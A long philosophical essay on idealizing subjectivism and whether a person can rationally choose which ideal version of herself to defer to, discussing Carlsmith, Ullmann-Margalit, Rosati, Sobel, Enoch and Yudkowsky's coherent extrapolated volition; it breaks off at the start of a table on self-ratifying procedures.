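# Whether one can rationally choose who to become and which ideal self to follow

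## The question and the argument that the choice cannot be rational

People who are unsure what to do, or what to care about, often ask what a better version of themselves would want. Someone in a quarrel might ask how it will look to her once she has calmed down, or someone weighing two careers might ask which she would want if she knew what the working days were like. Some philosophers have built a theory of value on this habit. *Idealizing subjectivism* is the view that something is valuable relative to a person because an ideal version of her would value it. But the same person could be improved in many ways, and the resulting versions of her may disagree. Only the unimproved person can decide which of them to follow. Whether she can do so rationally is a question for the theory of value, decision theory, and the philosophy of agency and personal identity.

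In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose Nora, who thinks of herself as an altruist and does not usually avoid books, learns to her dismay that this one would convert her too. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. It could be seen as brainwashing or as a way to discover a more compelling way to live, and Nora knows that she would see it the second way after reading it. Suppose she wants to live as her ideal self would have her live. One ideal self has read everything, including this novel, and is an egoist, while another has read everything except this novel and is still an altruist. Which of them should Nora defer to?

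Nora's *actual self* is Nora as she is now, with her present information, values and conflicts. An *ideal self* is a hypothetical version of her, improved in some stated way, and an *idealization procedure* is the process that turns the actual self into an ideal one. Reading everything is one such procedure, and reading everything except this novel is another. Nora's *ideal standard* is whatever she treats as the final authority on what she should value, usually the verdict of some ideal self. It is ultimate in the sense that she has no further standard by which to overrule it.

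A verdict has *normative authority* for Nora when it settles what she should do or value. She may be able to predict a verdict that lacks this authority. She can forecast that reading the novel would leave her praising egoism, but she could also forecast the opinions she would hold after a suitable blow to the head, and nobody thinks she should adopt those now. As Carlsmith remarks of the novel, such forecasts do not settle the question.

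Her case raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what she should do, given the values she has. As an altruist, she can answer that she should not read the novel, just as she should not take a drug that would make her callous. The second is which values she should acquire or keep. Her existing values can sometimes answer this too. If a donor offered to pay for a hospital in return for Nora reading the novel, she might have an excellent altruistic reason to become an egoist, but she would still be deciding by altruistic standards. The third question, which the donor's offer does not help answer, is which ideal self, if any, should have final authority over both what she does and what she comes to value.

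### Choosing and picking

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, in "Picking and Choosing" (1977), distinguished choosing an option from picking one. Cass Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes their definition of choosing, which says that a person chooses when differences in her preferences over the options determine which one she takes. She picks when she takes one without preferring it to the rest. Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, gives the example of a bowl of identical candies from which you may take only one. You have a reason to take a candy, because you would rather have one than not, but no reason to take any particular one.

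Picking is often sensible. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, describes the kinds of case in which the 1977 paper defends it. Two cans of pickles may be so alike that a shopper does equally well with either. Two doors may look alike when only one has a treasure behind it. Which door a person opens then matters a great deal, but she cannot tell them apart, so it is rational to open one at random. And a traveller who could find reasons to prefer one hotel may save herself the trouble and take any of them.

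Picking need not be trivial, and the options need not be identical. In a review of *Normal Rationality*, Ullmann-Margalit's collected papers, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew notes that people can pick between options when the differences they know of don't affect the options' value, or when they don't know the differences. He also mentions the policies people adopt for such occasions, like always taking the left-hand can. A shopper with that policy has a reason for her method but no reason to think the left-hand can is better. *The Concept of Picking* concludes that picking and choosing call for different kinds of justification, and that either can be desirable in the right circumstances. If Nora can only pick her ideal self, she is not necessarily doing something foolish, but she has no reason to take that ideal self over the other.

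### The trilemma

Ullmann-Margalit's work on life-changing decisions supplies most of the parts of an argument that Nora cannot rationally choose which ideal self has authority.

1. A person chooses rationally only if she has a reason for taking one option over the others, and she has such a reason only by some standard.
2. The standard by which she selects an ultimate standard is one she already has, or one that the selection would give her, or there is none.
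3. If she already has it, she is applying it. It keeps the last word, and she has not chosen an ultimate standard.
4. If the selection would give it to her, it supports the selection only once she has made it. Her reasoning is circular.
5. If there is none, nothing favours one candidate over another. Her selection is arbitrary, and she has picked.
6. A person who applies a standard she already has, reasons in a circle or picks has not rationally chosen an ultimate standard.
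7. Therefore nobody rationally chooses an ultimate standard.

Suppose Nora uses the standard she already has, altruism. By that standard the novel is dangerous, because an egoist Nora would do less for other people, so she should trust the ideal self who has not read it. This is not irrational, but altruism was her deciding standard before she began and still is when she finishes. She might object that she also believes in deferring to whoever has read more, which favors the egoist. Then that belief is her deciding standard, and it too was in place before she began and remains so afterward. If she says she once chose that belief, we can ask by what standard she chose it, and the trilemma starts again. If she never chose it, her ultimate standard is something she found herself with.

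Ullmann-Margalit posed a version of this difficulty in 1985. She used the word *opting* for a decision that a person knows will transform her and cannot be reversed, and in which the rejected option keeps a shadowy presence in her life afterwards. What it is rational for someone to do depends on her beliefs and desires, which make up her "rationality base". An opter exchanges one base for another, but she has to decide from within what Ullmann-Margalit calls the "prison" of the present one. Ullmann-Margalit also held that the opter cannot know what the new base will be like. Nora at least knows what the novel would turn her into, but the trilemma still applies to her. Even if she knew everything about the egoist she would become, she would still have to say which values to judge that woman by.

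Suppose, then, she judges the novel by the values it would give her. She would endorse having read it if it made her an egoist, but she would also endorse not having read it if she had left it alone, so her later approval cannot help her choose between the two. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) reports the story of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become the "boring type" once they were parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had predicted, and was happy. He now approved of having preferences that he had not wanted to acquire. When it comes to whether he chose rightly, Ullmann-Margalit asks who is putting the question, and on whose behalf anyone could answer it. A procedure is *self-ratifying* when the self it produces would endorse it. Carlsmith thinks this test is far too easy to pass, since a competent brainwasher could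 make his victim endorse the brainwashing.

Nora's present values and the values she would have afterwards both support leaving the novel unread, while only her later values support reading it. The advantage this gives to not reading is smaller than it looks, because her values would not change if she left the book alone, so the second endorsement repeats the first. The advantage also depends on her being able to stay as she is. Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes choosing between a new life and the present one from choosing between two new lives. If Nora had to read one of two novels, one that makes readers egoists and one that makes them hermits, she would afterwards endorse her choice, whichever she read. Only her present altruism could rank the two, and she would then again be applying a standard she already has.

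That leaves the possibility that Nora puts both altruism and egoism aside and decides without either. She can see that one ideal self gives her money away and the other keeps it, but she has no standard by which any difference counts for or against either self. So she can only pick. The comparison with the two doors makes her position seem better than it is. Someone who opens a door at random may be lucky, because the treasure is already behind one of them. Nora can't be lucky in that way, because neither ideal self is the better one until she has settled what counts as better.

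Ullmann-Margalit was willing to accept something close to this. The 1977 paper ends by suggesting that picking may lie at the core of what people are, and in later work that Ben-Menahem quotes, she held that people settle on their canons of morality, logic and rationality "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons". She did not infer that people who make such decisions are irrational. She had argued in *Opting* that people are irrational about something only if there is a rational way of going about it that they have failed to follow, and here there may be none.

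### Premises one could deny

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks that Nora can choose rationally has to reject at least one of them.

Premise 2 leaves out a standard that binds Nora whether or not she has it. If other people's welfare matters independently of anybody's attitudes, the egoist ideal self is mistaken, and Nora can look for reasons to think so. Idealizing subjectivists cannot give this reply, since on their view things are valuable for her because of an ideal self's attitudes. The premise also assumes that a person either has a standard or lacks it. But someone learning to love music seems to be acting on a value she does not yet fully grasp.

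Premise 3 assumes that applying a standard is incompatible with replacing it. Ben-Menahem traces this assumption to a picture of a person's norms as a deductive system, in which one derives theorems from axioms but cannot prove the axioms. She finds the same picture in the work of Menachem Fisch, who asks how a scientist can appraise the standards she uses to appraise everything else. Ben-Menahem thinks the picture is far too schematic, because people have no method for listing all their beliefs and norms, and they often discover that a commitment they thought was fundamental was superficial. She instead compares changing norms to how scientists amend a theory whose consequences turn out badly. Problems within a system can also prompt a change. Mathematicians worried for centuries about the status of Euclid's parallel postulate, and their attempts to settle it led to non-Euclidean geometry.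 On this model, Nora might find that her altruism has results she cannot accept, and revise it even though she has no deeper axiom from which to derive the revision.

Someone could also deny that a person must choose her standard all at once. Ullmann-Margalit thinks it reasonable, where possible, to break a big decision into small reversible steps, as when a couple live together for a while before deciding whether to marry. She also points out that "rational" may mean optimal, reasonable, or just not mad, and that her own doubts about opting concern the first sense. Premise 1 requires a reason to take one option over the others, and a person might choose reasonably without one.

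According to premise 5, to choose without a standard is to pick. Carlsmith expects that we can distinguish a choice that creates a standard from a mere pick, if only because a person who picks is indifferent between her options and a person deciding what to live for is not. He admits that he has no worked-out account of the difference. Chang (2015) offers an account of transformative choices, which change the chooser. This account requires giving up a fundamental assumption of the standard approaches to rational choice. Philosophers still disagree about what a person does when there are reasons for every option and those reasons do not decide between them. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses such cases.

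Finally, the argument assumes that the person who selects the standard is the same person who later has it. Ullmann-Margalit doubted this. As Ben-Menahem reports her view, a sharp enough break in someone's values makes it unclear whether the earlier and later values belong to the same person. If they do not, the egoist who has read the novel is not a version of Nora, and Nora is deciding whether to hand her life over to someone else.

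## Ideal selves as standards for actual people

Nora has to decide between ideal selves only if she has a reason to follow an ideal self at all. The usual argument that she does starts from ordinary ignorance. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1981), Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. The man wants to mix it with tonic and drink it, but Williams thinks it would be odd to say that he has a reason to do so. If the man knew what was in the bottle, he would not want to drink it, and it seems sensible for him to go by what he would want then.

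The drinker is wrong only about the means to something he wants, but better information can also change what people want for its own sake. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, but who would love it if he tried it. Eating pineapple could still be good for him, even though he is indifferent to it now. Sobel also describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Here too, what she would want with better information seems a better guide to her good than what she wants now.

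Subjectivists about well-being make a stronger claim. They hold that a person's informed desires make things good for her, rather than merely indicating what is good for her. A doctor's opinion may be an excellent guide to whether a patient is healthy, but it does not make him healthy. On the subjectivist view, the pineapple is good for the person *because* his informed self would want it. If ideal selves were only guides, Nora could in principle check their verdicts against whatever they were guides to, but she has nothing further to check them against if those verdicts are what make things valuable for her.

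### Three accounts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy" or be produced by it. In this process, a person repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times, without being told what she ought to want. Suppose a woman has hated dogs ever since one bit her in childhood. Her aversion is irrational if it would fade once she had often and vividly reminded herself how harmless most dogs are, and rational if it would persist. Brandt holds that what is good is what it is rational to desire.

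Peter Railton's "Facts and Values" (1986) defines a person's good as what an idealized version of him would want his actual self to want or pursue. The idealized version contemplates the person's present situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances", free of cognitive error, and faultless in reasoning from ends to means (quoted in Shemmer 2011, *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*).

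Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) argues that a person has a reason to do something in her circumstances if and only if her fully rational self would want her actual self to do it in those circumstances. For Smith, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes finding means to ends, and also adding and dropping desires to make the whole set more coherent and unified.

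Smith expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If he is right, Nora's altruist and egoist ideal selves cannot both be fully rational, and at most one of them has a claim on her. Neither Brandt's account nor Railton's depends on such convergence. It is hard to see why coherence would produce it, since thoroughly altruistic and thoroughly egoistic sets of desires can both be coherent. Sobel's 1999 paper "Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?" disputes Smith's expectation.

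### Advice and example

Railton and Smith both ask what the ideal self would want for the actual self, which often differs from what the ideal self would want for herself. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes someone who wants to go to the cinema and would benefit from looking up when the film starts. Her fully informed self already knows the time and has no desire to check, so if she copied that self, she would miss the film. But the informed self would still advise her to look up the time.

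Smith adapts a more violent case from Gary Watson. After a humiliating defeat, a squash player wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would feel no such urge and would walk over to shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, he would lose control and hit his opponent. His fully rational self is therefore a bad example for him to follow, but would advise him to leave the court as quickly as possible.

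A person's abilities matter as well as their self-control. Shemmer considers a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving difficult theorems. That self may want to spend the afternoon on a hard problem, but the labourer would not necessarily benefit from doing so. An adviser can consider what the labourer is able to enjoy.

Shemmer points out that the adviser then needs some standard for turning her own desires into advice. For example, John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but this shows only what would suit John. If an informed self wanted leisure for herself and drudgery for her actual self, we would think her perverse, not conclude that drudgery was good for her actual self. Proponents of the advice model seem to assume that the adviser has good will. But to have good will towards someone is to want her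 well-being, which is what they set out to define.

To avoid the circle, Shemmer requires that the adviser have good reason for her advice and that the actual self could in principle reasonably accept it. The actual self need not understand the justification, as long as someone she has good reason to trust could understand it. Shemmer gives the example of an informed self who has converted to a religion, which his information permits but does not require. He now thinks his actual self should convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the actual self to convert merely because the informed self would like him to.

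Nora's egoist self may be in the same position. If the truths in the novel permit egoism without requiring it, Nora could disregard the egoist's advice. This would protect her altruism, but only because her present outlook limits what she can reasonably accept. She would again be relying on a standard she already had. Shemmer concludes that this version of Railton's account is coherent but conflicts with our ordinary intuitions about well-being.

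### Whether one viewpoint can take in every life

A fully informed adviser has a great deal to know. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices between a secular and a religious life, or between a life in the arts and one in business. Whichever life a person chooses, she will come to value some of what belongs to it. Rosati argues that no single adviser could be in a position to compare all such lives. In outline, her argument is this:

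1. To determine what is good for a person, an adviser has to compare the lives open to her, and to do so she must fully appreciate what each would be like to live.
2. Only someone with certain feelings, capacities and concerns can fully appreciate certain lives.
3. The traits needed to appreciate one life may exclude those needed to appreciate another.
4. An adviser with a settled character will therefore fail to appreciate some of the lives, while one who changed her character to suit each life would have no character of her own from which to prefer any of them.
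5. So there is no fully informed viewpoint whose preferences could determine what is good for the person.

In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) illustrates the third premise with a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. Choosing between them means choosing whether to cultivate or suppress certain sensibilities, and a person must normally already have a particular character to appreciate either life fully. Norlin does not think Rosati has shown that the adviser is impossible, only that trying to imagine such a person leads to vexing problems.

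The third premise is easier to doubt if a person can have incompatible traits at different times. A woman who was painfully shy at fifteen and is confident at forty seems able to compare the two conditions, though she was never in both at once. Sobel's 1994 article, "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being", examines two ways an adviser might similarly experience incompatible traits at different times.

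An adviser might live the lives one after another, remembering each as she goes on to the next. But what she has already lived through changes what she can experience afterwards. In Sobel's example, an adviser who remembers kisses from earlier lives can't experience the first kiss of a later life as a first kiss, as the person actually living that life would. Changing the order of the lives only changes which of them she experiences with the wrong history.

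Alternatively, she might live each life and forget it before beginning the next, so that she comes to each one fresh. At the end, she regains all the memories and compares the lives. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* reports Sobel's objection that suddenly recalling a life from one evaluative perspective may be very unlike living it from another. Suppose that one of the lives was devout. She now remembers praying, but she also remembers several lives in which she thought nobody heard prayers. She remembers that prayer consoled her, but she may not be able to judge from this what the consolation was worth to her when she believed.

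Sobel has other worries about this adviser. The return of so many memories might drive her mad. Stipulating that she stays sane may not help, because perhaps nobody who could stay sane would be enough like the original person to set the standard for her good. The adviser might also judge that her actual self would be better off dead, much as someone with a severe brain injury might despair of his life by comparing it with what he had before. That judgment would reflect the contrast between the two lives, not how good the actual self's life is. And since a person's evaluative outlook changes over the years, idealizing her at twenty and at sixty might produce two advisers who disagree.

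Some of Sobel's critics think he asks too much of the adviser. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by Gwern, surveys their replies. Anton Tupa argues in his doctoral thesis that an adviser could assess a life without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. Stephen Campbell proposes that the adviser compare lives in pairs, and he accepts a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. Gwern thinks Sobel's argument depends on an adviser who never errs, a standard that no way of making moral judgments meets.

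These replies are convincing if we only want evidence about a person's good. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, which discusses a proposal that artificial intelligence should act on an extrapolation of what people want, similarly distinguishes an account that defines value, which has to be right in every case, from a method for finding out what someone values, which can be useful despite its errors. But tolerating errors is harder for a subjectivist who says that the adviser's verdict makes something good, because an adviser can be approximately right only if something else determines what would be exactly right. The subjectivist might appeal to the verdict of a perfect adviser, but Rosati and Sobel have argued that there could not be one. He might do better to accept that some lives have no ranking relative to one another.

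Another response is to require the adviser to know less. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments against accounts on which the adviser knows everything about the person's options do not apply to accounts on which the adviser knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing. It is much more plausible that such an adviser could exist, but the actual person's limits then help determine what is good for that person.

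David Velleman's objection, in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988), would apply even to an adviser who knew very little. The same facts can affect a person's desires differently depending on whether she takes them in through words, pictures or some other medium. Brandt asks for vivid representation, but there may be many vivid ways to represent a fact and no uniquely correct one. If so, there is no single set of desires that a person would have if she confronted the facts. A dry report could contain every truth in Nora's novel and leave her an altruist, so her two ideal selves might know the same facts and differ only in how they learned them.

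Loeb (1995) argues that accounts of this kind appeal to us because of two intuitions that no single theory can adequately accommodate. We expect a person's good to be something that could move her, and we expect her to understand it better as she learns more. The labourer's case shows how these can conflict. As his informed self learns more, it understands the options better, but its enthusiasms have less to do with what moves the labourer. According to Gwern's summary, Loeb also objects that learning enough might take lifetimes, and that judgments about what is good might keep changing with new information. Limiting the information to the science of the person's own day would prevent some of this, but Loeb thinks it would make her good depend, implausibly, on when she lived.

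### Whether a person should care what her informed self wants

Rosati has a separate argument that is meant to work even if an ideal adviser is possible. It concerns the adviser's authority:

1. Something is good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about. When she is calm and aware of the available information, the fact that her informed self would want it for her must matter to her.
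2. To become fully informed, she might have to acquire emotional capacities and motives that she now lacks, possibly along with traits she finds repugnant.
3. She might then care neither about what her informed self wants for her nor about the fact that this self wants it.
4. So the wishes of her informed self do not always determine what is good for her.

Norlin's example is a person who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her informed self must have empathy. But if she has none herself, she may be unmoved by what an empathetic version of her would want, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. Norlin thinks that whether real people would be so indifferent is an empirical question. According to Shemmer, Rosati herself qualifies the argument by allowing that a person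 can give authority to a very different informed self, as long as that self's standpoint answers to the concerns that led the person to look for a better viewpoint.

The objection is most troubling when someone is deciding what kind of person to be. A timid man may admire courage, though almost all his present motives favour staying out of trouble. If his informed self only worked out how to satisfy those motives, it would help him avoid trouble more effectively. Rosati claims that full information accounts identify a person with her current motives and so can't properly address questions about what to become, since her ideals may conflict with those motives.

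Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among their motives. The timid man wants to be brave, and an adviser who considers everything he cares about will consider that wish too. Beaulieu also argues that the changes involved in becoming fully informed are beneficial, so a person has no reason to distrust their results.

Beaulieu's first point seems correct. It would be strange to count the man's wish to avoid a quarrel as one of his motives but not his wish to be braver. Still, an ideal is more than another desire to be weighed. Buss describes ideals as commitments that affect what a person takes herself to have reason to do. Someone who has internalized the ideal of being a good enough daughter will see the fact that a woman is her mother as a reason to treat her in certain ways. If ideals do this, gaining or losing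 one changes which facts a person counts as reasons, as well as how strongly she wants various things.

Beaulieu's reply also leaves open what happens to an ideal as the person becomes informed. Altruism is one of Nora's ideals, and the self who reads everything begins with it but has lost it by the end. Including Nora's ideals among her motives therefore does not ensure that the final verdict will reflect them. If we required her ideal self to keep her present ideals, she would learn from the information how to live up to them but not whether to have them, which is the question Rosati said the account could not address.

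Here Beaulieu needs the claim that the changes are beneficial. But the account defines what is good for Nora by what her informed self would want, so we can't establish that becoming informed is good for her without already trusting that self. Nor can we appeal to her present altruism, since the changes would destroy it. The claim is more plausible for the timid man, who might learn more about danger and find that he had exaggerated it. He could then welcome the change because it served an ideal he had held all along.

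Rosati later proposed what Sobel calls a "two-tier" account, based on the desires a person would have under conditions she herself finds authoritative when sober and aware. This addresses the alienation by giving the actual person a say in how she is idealized, though critics can object that the choice of procedure is circular.

### Why a subjectivist should idealize at all

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) raises a difficulty that would remain even if a perfect adviser existed and everyone cared what she thought. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch battery is charged, because the time does not depend on what your watch shows, and a watch in good order is more likely to be right. But suppose the time were whatever your watch showed. Then a dying battery could not make the watch wrong, and you would not have that reason to replace the battery.

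According to Enoch, we trust calm and well-informed judges for the same kind of reason, since anger and ignorance make people miss the truth. But a subjectivist denies that there is a truth about a person's good that is independent of her attitudes. Relying on her actual desires gives him implausible results, such as recommending the petrol. He can rely on her idealized desires instead, but Enoch asks what reason he has to do so besides getting more plausible results. The subjectivist seems to be adjusting his theory to match answers he already thinks are right.

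Enoch also considers the suggestion that idealizing merely follows ordinary practice, since people try to imagine an option fully before judging it. He thinks they do this because they believe they are discovering values that exist independently of them. He makes an exception for subjectivists who admit they are revising the ordinary conception of value. Sobel notes that this exception is significant because both Brandt and Railton present their theories as revisions of this kind.

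Sobel replies that idealization does track an independent truth about what the options would be like. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, taste them when she is equally hungry, and try them in different orders. These precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour. The testers need not think that there is a correct favourite independent of her tastes, and they can run the test without knowing which flavour will win. Sobel adds that a philosopher who wanted to rig a theory would be unlikely to use a fully informed self, since critics complain that nobody could know much about what such a self would want.

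On Sobel's view, a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it really is. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. A subjectivist who gives authority to her informed desires therefore still gives authority to what she wants, and only makes sure that she wants things as they really are.

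Enoch also holds that subjectivists should start from actual desires, because only these keep a person from being alienated from her own good. Sobel finds this unconvincing. Travellers ask local people which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the desires formed after hearing the answer would be threateningly alien. People are also sometimes alienated from their actual desires. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, where he observes that philosophers who base normative facts on our responses rarely count all of our actual responses. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked the very different roles idealization can play in a subjectivist theory.

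Sobel's reply explains why the petrol drinker should defer to a version of himself who knows what is in the bottle. It gives less reason to defer to a self improved in other ways. An accurate forecast requires information and imagination, but Smith also asks for a more coherent set of desires, and a subjectivist would need some further reason to require that. Sobel also accepts that his rationale supports an idealization only to the extent that it can provide the forecast, and he argued in his 1994 article that no one could have such a forecast of all the lives open to her.

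The ice cream test works partly because the taster's preferences stay the same while she compares the flavours. As Norlin points out in explaining Rosati, choosing licorice over peach does not leave you with different tastes, whereas choosing one way of life over another may well do so. Nora's novel would change her tastes in this way. Her altruist and egoist selves could both know exactly what it would be like for her to give her money away or keep it. They would still want different things for her, and a more accurate forecast would not correct either of them.

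## Deciding which way of idealizing a person counts

Nora's ideal selves disagree because different procedures produced them, so a subjectivist who wants to tell her which self to follow has to say which procedure counts. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith defines idealizing subjectivism without specifying which procedure to use. Something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, *and because*, she would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure. The attitudes might be desires, judgments, commitments or plans. Something valuable relative to her gives her reasons to act, though it may give nobody else any.

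A realist can't accept the word "because". He might agree with the subjectivist that Nora's ideal self would value kindness, but he thinks she would value it because it is good, not that it is good because she would value it. He can therefore recommend whichever procedure is most likely to get the right answer. The subjectivist can't, for the reason Enoch gave with his watch example. On the subjectivist's view, there is no right answer until he has settled on a procedure.

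The subjectivist could choose an idealizing procedure more easily if people were built like Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have entered "maximize paperclips" in a slot reserved for its goals. We could make Clippy as knowledgeable and intelligent as we liked, then check the slot to make sure its goal was the same. But we could also learn what Clippy values by checking the slot, without idealizing it. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a jumble of desires, habits, beliefs and intuitions that the procedure has to turn into a set of values. So the subjectivist can't look for a procedure that leaves Nora's values unchanged, because on his view her values are whatever the procedure produces.

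Still, he needs a way to exclude blows to the head, and he might hope it would exclude the egoist novel too. One test is whether the method of persuasion would have worked for any message. If an orator could convince Nora of anything, she has reason to distrust what he convinces her of. But people also become attached to whichever town they happen to grow up in, and we don't usually call that brainwashing. And the novel may pass the test, since it might convert people only because of what it says about egoism. Carlsmith describes another hard case, a machine so blissful that people who spend time in it come to regard being in it as the highest good. It affects their brains in much the same way as travel or falling in love, only more strongly. Someone who now cares more about other things than about pleasure could see the machine as addictive, or as showing her how good pleasure is.

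Carlsmith considers three ways to specify the procedure for idealizing a person: without mentioning her attitudes, by her actual attitudes, and by the attitudes she would have if idealized.

### Full information

Giving people full information is the best candidate for a procedure that suits everyone. It would help the man who is about to drink petrol, but subjectivists also want to idealize people with a different kind of problem. One of Carlsmith's examples is Harriet, who sadistically wants a colleague to fail and wishes she didn't. Another is Giovanni, who thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. He also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. To idealize Harriet and Giovanni, we have to decide which of their conflicting attitudes they should give up,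 rather than correct their choice of means to a settled end.

Carlsmith finds another argument for full information more appealing. If nothing is valuable independently of our attitudes, a fully informed person has nothing left to learn from the world, so she has no reason to put off a decision. But this seems to show only that she is ready to decide. Giovanni could know everything about suits and drowning children and still have three convictions that can't all be true. Many subjectivists agree with Hume that we can't work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake. If they are right, learning the rest of the facts won't help Giovanni.

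There may be more than one way to fully inform a person. Someone who learned the same things in a different order could end up with different values, as often happens in ordinary life. Carlsmith imagines a man who meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met somebody else first, he might have found Seneca dull. Nora, too, might become an egoist if she read the novel first, but be unmoved by it if she read it after a thousand memoirs by nurses, even if she eventually read everything in both cases. The subjectivist could specify an order, but would then have to explain why that order is special.

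It is also unclear what kind of creature could have so much information. Carlsmith supposes that a fully informed version of himself might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines this self showing him its favourite world, in which light bounces among tiny mirror-like machines that are computing something no human concept describes. The self says that what they compute is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith says he would rather create a world of happy puppies, it tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he became this self, but he can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or lost touch with everything he cares about.

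We can also imagine giving an ant or a dog a galaxy-sized mind. Yet someone deciding whether to put down her dog Fido would hardly think the decision depended on the opinion of a godlike being that had once been Fido. Carlsmith admits that this is more a misgiving than a precise objection. One might answer that people, unlike dogs, can wonder what they would think if they knew more, and can decide to defer to the answer. This difference is plausible, but it means that the ideal self gets its authority from the person's attitude toward it, and full information was supposed to be a standard independent of her attitudes.

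A subjectivist who adds further requirements has to defend each of them. If he requires the ideal self to be calm, he has to explain why calm judgments deserve more trust than heated ones. If he requires *reflective equilibrium*, the state someone reaches by adjusting her principles and her judgments about cases until they fit together, he has to say how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. Carlsmith considers the suggestion that we use the standards that work in subjects like physics, where we can test our conclusions. If physicists do well to prefer simple theories, perhaps Giovanni should too. But simplicity is useful in physics, let us suppose, because the truth about the physical world is often simple. The subjectivist thinks there is no independent truth about what Giovanni should value, so he can't give the same reason for preferring simplicity there.

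### The procedure a person now prefers

Perhaps, then, the subjectivist should ask Nora how she would like to be idealized. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) relies partly on such wishes. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", to the extent that they would then agree. He adds that the AI should extrapolate their wishes in the way they would wish it to.

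Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who has decided to murder Steve. Fred says he has to stop Steve from hurting people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve for him would not help Fred. Fred already wants to become the ideal self that matters here, so its authority over him does not seem to come from outside.

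But a person's wishes about who to be can conflict. Nora may want to be someone who never hides from an argument, and also someone whose concern for other people no argument could destroy. Given what the novel would do to her, she can't be both, so "the person she wishes she were" doesn't describe anyone in particular. Yudkowsky points out that being unsure what kind of person to be may leave someone unsure about many other decisions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of his proposal, includes self-control among the ways to improve a person, but acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of her ought to control the others. Asking an ideal Nora to resolve the conflict wouldn't help, because Nora can't decide how to idealize herself. Carlsmith compares this to telling people who disagree about the best voting procedure to vote on it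 using the best procedure.

Nora may already have made up her mind without realizing it, if her psychology contains a method for working out what to value and she just hasn't finished using it. Carlsmith doubts that most people have a definite method. How someone would go about improving himself might depend on the weather, what he had for breakfast or which books he happened to have read. We could ask him which of these occasions best represents his real plan, but his answer might depend on the same things.

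Even when a person's wishes about his own desires are clear, we may wonder why they should prevail over his other desires. Harriet wants her colleague to fail but also wants to be rid of that desire. Most of us side with the second desire, but perhaps only because we prefer kindness to cruelty. Suppose a tender-hearted businessman admires ruthlessness and wishes he could stop pitying his competitors. If wishes about one's own desires always take priority, his ideal self is ruthless. But it seems at least as plausible that he should act on his pity and stop admiring ruthlessness.

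If Nora's actual attitudes determine how to idealize her, she also can't be wrong about how to do it. Yet people do criticize their methods of reflection for where they lead. Nora might think that she should read as widely as possible, discover that this would make her an egoist, and count that against reading so widely. If her present view about reading determines which ideal self has authority, she has no basis for this criticism. The subjectivist could count all her attitudes, including her altruism, but he would then need a way to weigh her altruism against her trust in reading, which he had hoped the procedure would provide.

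Some people's preferred procedures seem plainly bad. Carlsmith mentions those who would settle their beliefs and values very early and stay ignorant forever. Subjectivists generally want ideal selves to be well informed. But if they say that these people wouldn't choose such a procedure if they were more ideal, they are no longer relying on people's actual attitudes.

### The procedure an ideal self would prefer

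Suppose the right procedure for idealizing Nora is the one she would choose if she were idealized. We then have to say which procedure would idealize her before she makes that choice. If we answer "the right one", the account is circular. We could try to avoid this by looking for a self-ratifying procedure, which is one that Nora would choose if that same procedure had idealized her.

To see what can go wrong, suppose Nora is considering three procedures for idealizing herself. In *R* she reads everything, in a fixed order. In *S* she avoids anything that would convert her to different values. In *D* she lets copies of herself debate until they agree. For any procedure *p*, let *E(p)* be the procedure that the self produced by *p* would choose for idealizing Nora. Then *p* is self-ratifying when *E(p) = p*. Suppose the results are as follows.

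| Procedure | What the resulting self thinks | Procedure it would choose |
|---|---|---|
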